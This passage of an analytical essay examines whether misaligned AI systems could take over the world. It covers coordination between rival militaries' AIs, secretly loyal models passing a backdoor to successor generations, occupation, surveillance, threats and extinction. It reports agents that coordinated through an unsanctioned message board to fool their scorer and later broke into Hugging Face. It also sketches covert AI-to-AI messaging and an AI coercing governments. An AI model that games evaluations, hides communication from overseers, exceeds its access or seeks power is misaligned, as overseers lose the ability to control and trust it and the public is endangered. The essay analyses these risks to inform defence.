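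To act together, the systems would need either the same aims or a way to reach an agreement. Shulman thinks they could communicate through encrypted messages, or through text on public web pages that only another AI would understand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. These agents all belonged to one company, worked on the same evaluation and could reach the same internal server, and many shared the aim of fooling the program that scored them.

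An American military AI and a Chinese one would start with none of these advantages. They would have to find a way to communicate across networks that both militaries work hard to keep separate, and then each would have to trust a system built by the other country. Either government could set a trap by posing as a disloyal AI.

AI systems in different countries might be able to rebel at the same time without talking to each other. Suppose each system would rebel only if it expected the others to, the same problem officers face in a coup. A public event, such as an AI uprising in one country, could signal all of them to act, much as a radio broadcast does for an army. The signal would work across borders, but only among systems that already had reason to think the others were disloyal and would treat them as allies.

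### Staying hidden

Patel defended the idea of a hidden, universal weakness with an example from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In a lecture published in 1984, Thompson described altering a compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. The altered compiler put a secret password into the login program. Whenever it compiled a new compiler, it added the same alteration. Anyone who read the code of either program would find nothing wrong.

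Patel remembered this as giving Thompson access to every Unix machine, which it did not. But the trick shows how a weakness can survive after people have replaced every program they can inspect. Forethought describes an AI version in which a chief executive orders AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to the next until the models reach the military. Misaligned AI systems that designed their successors could do this for their own ends.

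Heavy use in war would expose many ordinary faults. If one Hornet in a thousand turned on its own side at random, Ukraine would have seen about ten cases in three months. But heavy use would not expose a system that behaved normally until it received a signal. Autonomous weapons are also hard to check afterwards, because a drone that flies without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

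People can also see a warning and misjudge it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a message board that its agents had improvised, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, and in July the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Still, a secret shared by nine militaries has many chances to come out. Suppose each has a 10% chance per year of discovering the problem, independently of the others. The chance that none of them discovers it in three years is

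0.9²⁷ ≈ 6%

Nine separate militaries are therefore better protected than one if whoever finds the flaw warns the others, but the finder might keep it secret. Shulman notes that major intelligence agencies keep large stocks of undisclosed software flaws for their own use. An agency that found a way into a rival's drones would probably add it to its stock, and a government that found a flaw in its own drones might hide it for fear of looking weak.

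Disloyal systems would also have to decide when to act. The longer they waited, the more weapons governments would have given them, but the more likely someone would be to discover their disloyalty.

### What one shared compromise does to the odds

The earlier calculation for nine nuclear-armed states gave a 0.2% chance that nine independent seizures would all succeed if each had a 50% chance. Now add a 10% chance that one shared compromise reaches all nine and delivers every one of them. The probability of taking all nine is then

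0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5⁹) ≈ 10.2%

Almost all of this comes from the shared compromise. Making each country harder to seize in other ways barely changes the total, but keeping one country out of the compromise's reach can change it a great deal:

| Chance of seizing each state without the compromise | All nine fall, if the compromise can reach all nine | All nine fall, if it can reach only eight |
|---|---|---|
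| 50% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the attacker has to take the ninth state by another method, and the scaling problem returns. The ninth state would face eight captured arsenals, so its chances would depend heavily on whether it could still retaliate.

The 10% is an invented figure for the chance that all three conditions hold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that armies come to depend on AI to use force, a 40% chance that their AI systems could then act together, and, if both are true, a 50% chance that nobody finds out in time. Multiplying these gives 10%. For late 2026 the figure should be close to zero, because people still launch most of the weapons and could stop. The estimate for the 2030s depends mostly on how far automation goes and how similar armies' AI systems become, and present evidence doesn't settle either.

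### Why a human plotter gains less

Suppose the head of an American AI company secretly made its military systems loyal to one person. If the Pentagon bought enough of them, that person might seize the United States, and perhaps some allies that had bought the same systems. Russia and China would not have bought them, so the plotter would have to break into their forces separately, and each attempt could expose the plan. Even with an 80% chance of success against each of the other eight nuclear powers, the chance of succeeding against all eight would be about 17%.

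Accidental faults abroad would not help the plotter much either. A flaw that made Chinese drones disobey Beijing would not give a plotter in Washington control of them. It would weaken China, which might help an attacker with a large army, but the plotter would still have to win a war against China.

Misaligned AI systems would already be inside each state, because its own government would have installed them. They would not all need to be secretly loyal to one person, as long as they preferred one another's success to continued human control. That is a strong assumption about systems built by rival states. If it held, though, national borders would give much less protection against these systems than against a human plotter.

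A human with a very large lead in AI might be able to hack every rival's forces anyway, and the more those rivals had automated, the more the human could capture. The takeover would then depend mainly on the lead in AI, as it would in attempts to outgrow or disarm other countries.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties could give someone control of the whole force. The US government has adopted a similar policy, partly for other reasons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system soldiers rely on. Michael also worries that a single supplier might fall behind its competitors.

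Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being secretly compromised. If one supplier provides everything, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is disloyal. If three independent suppliers each provide a third, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is disloyal rises to 27%. This is a good tradeoff for preventing a world takeover, which requires defeating everybody, but a worse one for preventing a coup at home, where plotters have often won with a small part of the army.

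The benefit also disappears quickly if the suppliers are not independent. A 5% chance that a single cause compromises all three would raise the chance that they are all disloyal from 0.1% to about 5%.

Real suppliers overlap. The Pentagon's eight companies include chip and cloud firms as well as model developers, and Nvidia has invested in Reflection. The military runs both OpenAI's and xAI's models inside Maven, so a compromise of Maven could affect the output users see from either model. The White House memorandum that warns against relying on a single vendor also orders agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models, which could spread a bad tool as quickly as a useful one. Suppliers may also use the same AI coding tools to write their software.

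Working separately doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

A more reliable safeguard would be to keep some forces, above all nuclear ones, that people can operate with the AI switched off. These forces would also need communications that don't depend on the AI, since a loyal crew can still act on a false order. They would cost more and react more slowly than automated forces, and in Shulman's scenario each government would be afraid to keep them because its rivals might not do the same.

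## Would a takeover have to govern every country?

A general who takes power in a coup can collect taxes the next morning because the tax collectors still come to work. If someone defeated every army in the world, officials in the defeated countries might have fled, gone on strike or joined a resistance. The victor would have to win them over, replace them or manage without them. How hard that would be depends on what the victor wants, because some kinds of takeover involve very little governing.

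### Policing eight billion people

Planners often estimate the size of an occupying force from the number of inhabitants rather than the number of rebels, since the force has to protect or control the whole population. The best-known guideline is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995). For the whole world it gives

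8.2 billion × 20 / 1,000 = 164 million

The world has somewhat more than 20 million active troops, so 164 million is perhaps seven or eight times as many. Human soldiers also need time at home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed at any moment, soldiers on six-month tours get a year between them. At that rate, keeping 164 million deployed would take a total force of nearly 500 million.

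Twenty per thousand is near the top of the range that Quinlivan found in past operations, which the article calls suggestive rather than definitive:

| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio for the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, police-style occupation after the war | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Punjab, Indian campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 | 47 million |
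| Dominican Republic, American intervention of 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| Malaya in 1952, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 164 million |

The ratios for Malaya and Northern Ireland include police as well as soldiers. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two thirds of the force, and most of them were local people. An occupier that kept the existing police working would therefore start with much of the force it needed, as coup plotters do.

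Not every place would need 20 per thousand at the same time, either. Suppose a tenth of humanity lived in places that needed that many, while the rest needed only 2.3 police officers per thousand, as the United States had in the 1990s. The total would be about 33 million, and many of them are already in uniform.

Later researchers have also found little support for a threshold of 20 troops per thousand. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, traces the figure to questionable assumptions. The US Army put it in its counterinsurgency manual in 2006, but *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford 2016) recounts that American doctrine had dropped such benchmarks by 2014. One of the studies Woodford surveys put the minimum at 2.8 per thousand. Another found a 50 to 60% chance of success at 20 to 25 per thousand, and a chance above 75% at more than 40. Jeffrey Friedman studied 173 insurgencies and estimated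 that going from 5 to 80 troops per thousand in the area of fighting raised the chance of success by less than 15%.

If Friedman is right, the need for a force of 164 million is not much of a barrier, because a far smaller force would do nearly as well. But building more robots would also do little to rescue a failing occupation.

### Occupiers who planned to leave

The record of military occupations is poor. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged seven of them successes, four mixed and thirteen failures. An occupation counted as a success if it secured the occupier's interests for the long term and the results justified the cost. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

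Edelstein argues that occupations usually need a long time to succeed, but that people grow less willing to accept foreign rule the longer it lasts. Germany and Japan after 1945 were exceptions. Their people needed help to rebuild ruined countries, feared the Soviet Union as the Americans did, and had reason to believe that the Americans would eventually go home. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein's later book covers 26 cases and describes the same paradox, in which success takes a massive commitment that itself provokes nationalist resistance.

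A conqueror of the whole world could offer people help with rebuilding, but not protection from a foreign enemy, because none would remain. It also could not credibly promise to leave, since a takeover implies lasting control.

Still, Edelstein's 13 failures in 24 cases can't be read as a failure rate for world conquerors, because he counts only occupiers who intended to hand the country back. That excludes colonies, annexations and wartime occupations such as Germany's in France. Some of the occupations failed because the occupier decided the country was no longer worth the trouble. The United States left Haiti in 1934, after 19 years, when it no longer saw a foreign threat there that justified staying. A dictator or an AI system that meant to stay forever might not weigh whether staying was worthwhile, or might give much less weight to the lives it was sacrificing.

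### How Britain governed India

Colonial rulers did intend to stay, and the British ruled India with few soldiers and officials relative to its population. In 1901 the subcontinent had about 294 million inhabitants. The army had roughly 75,000 British soldiers and twice as many Indian ones, which was less than one soldier per thousand people in all. The senior civil service had about a thousand officials, nearly all British. At the same ratios, ruling today's world would take about six million soldiers, two million of them from the conqueror's own side, and 28,000 senior officials.

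Britain could do this because Indians did most of the governing. Indian clerks, policemen and village headmen ran the provinces under British direction. In the rest of the country, which held nearly a quarter of the population, more than 500 princes ruled under British supervision. At the larger courts, a British official called a Resident advised the prince, who knew that Britain could depose him. Most princes had more to lose from rebelling than from obeying, and several helped the British put down the revolt of 1857.

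A conqueror who rules indirectly gains much of what coup plotters gain, but can do so in many countries. The existing ruler of each country obeys the conqueror, so the administration keeps working. The conqueror can repeat this across borders because an outside army, which coup plotters don't have, enforces the obedience. An AI system that had already won the fighting could likewise leave presidents and ministries in place and give orders to a few hundred people.

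Indirect rule leaves subjects the means to organise against their ruler. The Indian National Congress spent decades persuading people to withhold their cooperation, and in 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. The British left the following year. To stop its subjects from reversing the takeover, an indirect ruler would need to know what its local governments were planning and be able to keep them from acting together.

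### Would AI surveillance end insurgency?

Patel suggested to Shulman that the Taliban's victory over the Americans showed that better technology isn't necessarily decisive. The Taliban fought with rifles of a decades-old design and lost more people but still won, as the Vietcong had before them.

Shulman answered that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position and kill anywhere they chose, but the ethical, legal and reputational limits they accepted made it hard to suppress an insurgency and violence between individuals. He thinks AI would be overwhelmingly strong at this. Billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones, and AI could supply the labour to watch and listen to everyone. A regime could also make people carry devices that would detect a rebellion and kill the rebels at once, an idea he takes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. It could use satellites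 to track down anyone without one. Shulman concludes that people would have to prevent an AI takeover much earlier, because no resistance movement could undo it.

Both men oversimplified the two wars. North Vietnam's regular army took Saigon with tanks in 1975, two years after American combat troops had left, so insurgents did not win that war by themselves. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces bombed villages and drove millions of people out of the country in the 1980s, and they still withdrew, so restraint alone does not explain why occupiers failed there. But the Afghan rebels had bases in Pakistan and weapons from abroad, and the Vietcong had North Vietnam's support. Rebels against a ruler of the whole world would have no friendly state to help them. In this respect, the world would be easier to hold than Afghanistan, though only after the last independent state had fallen.

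Research on insurgency supports Shulman's emphasis on information. *Small Wars, Big Data* treats insurgency as mainly a competition for information. Rebels look like everyone else, so a government cannot defeat them unless local people identify them. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) gives a similar explanation for why states routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less in the twentieth. Armies mechanised after the First World War, and soldiers in vehicles learned less from the people around them. Scholars still dispute how much mechanisation matters. If it does matter, robot soldiers could make the problem worse unless their sensors could gather the information that soldiers get from local people.

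Whether sensors could do so depends partly on how rarely they flag innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an active rebel, which is 820,000 people worldwide, and the system catches 99% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 82 million innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged are rebels. If it wrongly flags only one person in 100,000, about nine in ten are rebels. The difference matters even to a ruler with no scruples, because people who obey out of fear do so expecting obedience to keep them safe, and they lose that reason to obey if the system punishes a hundred innocent people for every rebel.

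People can also leave their phones at home. A ruler could treat anyone without a signal as a suspect, but that works only while most people still carry phones and someone keeps the networks and power stations running.

Detecting a rebel is useless unless a force can reach the place and act. At 20 robots per thousand people, an all-robot force would need 164 million of them, or fewer if they could work around the clock. At an illustrative price of $20,000 each, they would cost about $3.3 trillion, somewhat more than the world spent on defence in 2025. A ruler with most of the world's factories could afford that, and might not have to build them all, because civilian robots could already be in place. RAND warns that millions of them could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". As of late 2026, though, no robot force could search a city house by house.

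Shulman's description also applies only to territory where the government has already surrendered and the AI controls the sky. Surveillance of this kind could make a conquest permanent, which no empire has managed, but it doesn't explain how the conqueror would get past the armies of nine nuclear powers.

### Goals that need less government

A would-be conqueror could also ask for less than obedience from everyone. The goal determines how much of the work remains:

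| Goal | What the attacker can skip | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule everyone | Nothing | Overcome every state, then keep an administration working in each |
| Disable organised resistance | Taxes, courts and most policing | Overcome every armed force and stop any from being rebuilt |
| Hold humanity under threat | Defeating each army and holding territory | Make every government believe the threat, and survive their response |
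| Kill everyone | Winning anyone's lasting obedience | Reach isolated communities and manage without human workers |

Disabling organised resistance would be enough for a world takeover. The attacker could destroy armies, weapons factories and large data centres but otherwise let people govern themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraq militarily weak for twelve years with inspections, sanctions and air patrols, without governing most of the country.

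Other attempts went worse. Edelstein separates occupations that tried to rebuild a country's political system from more limited ones that only tried to stop it from becoming a threat. Nine of the seventeen rebuilding attempts had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven limited occupations. For example, Allied troops occupied the Rhineland after the First World War to keep Germany weak, but Germany rearmed soon after they left.

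The number of countries makes this harder. If each of 193 defeated states had a 1% chance per year of secretly rebuilding a dangerous force, the chance that at least one would do so within a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 86%

To bring that below 2%, the attacker would have to cut each state's chance to about one in 10,000. It could tolerate more failures if it noticed them early enough to strike again. But it would have to defeat all the armies first, so this goal removes the problem of occupation and leaves the scaling problem unchanged.

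### Ruling by threat

A threat could reduce the scaling problem, because the same threat can reach every government at once. In May 1940 German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht, and the Dutch army surrendered that day. Most Dutch civil servants stayed at their posts, so the Germans inherited a working administration after killing a tiny fraction of the country's almost nine million people.

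However, German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands, and the Dutch could not retaliate against Berlin as a nuclear power could. Russia has been able to destroy American cities for decades, but that has not enabled it to choose the American president.

In Shulman's scenario, an AI with biological weapons starts with a more modest demand. It tells governments not to bomb its server farms while it builds robots that can survive without people. Patel objected that governments should prefer losing most of their citizens to losing all power to the AI, since they would know where its demands were leading. Shulman replied that refusing would mean certain death now, while complying would leave them a chance to catch up later or to find that the AI's promises were true. He thought the threat would hold off countermeasures and give the AI time, but would not be enough to take over everything.

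Governments that gave in over the server farms might face a much stronger AI a year later. The threat would have helped the AI survive the period when it was weakest, but the AI would still have to overcome the states or get them to surrender.

Whether a threat is believable also depends on who makes it. A human group that threatened to start a worldwide catastrophe would have to live through it, so others might reasonably doubt the threat. Shulman thinks AI systems might not care about losing individual copies if some survived with equipment that could rebuild industry from a few remote sites. He calls such equipment an extreme technological demand because today's industry depends on huge supply chains.

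### Would killing everyone be easier?

Conquerors have usually wanted the people they conquered as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Patel pointed out that this gives them a reason to spare the population, and that an AI might have no such reason. It would then not need an administration or people who accept its rule.

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether an AI would try. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tested it against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction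 from pandemics or climate change if an AI deliberately made them far worse than anything in history, though either would be immensely hard to carry out.

The team found that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the danger, and persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating as society collapsed, because it would still need to kill the survivors after most people were dead.

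If the aim were to kill everyone rather than govern them, the main obstacle would be how widely people are scattered, not their division into states. Borders and armies would do little to stop a danger that spread by itself, but a remote community that cut itself off might escape. Killing 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 820,000 people, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

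Extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover, though. Scattered survivors without an army or a power grid could not reverse a takeover, so an attacker could have taken over the world long before it killed the last of them. The difficulty of extinction is therefore only weak evidence that a takeover would be difficult. RAND's second and third requirements would still apply to many takeovers without extinction, since an AI can't use weapons it doesn't control or carry out a plot that people expose.

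The fourth requirement gives even a hostile AI a reason to keep people alive for a while. Until machines can do all the mining, building and repair that other machines depend on, killing the workers would also shut down the data centres. An AI that tried to take over before then would have to pay, deceive or frighten enough people to keep its power stations and chip factories running, and would need some way of governing them.
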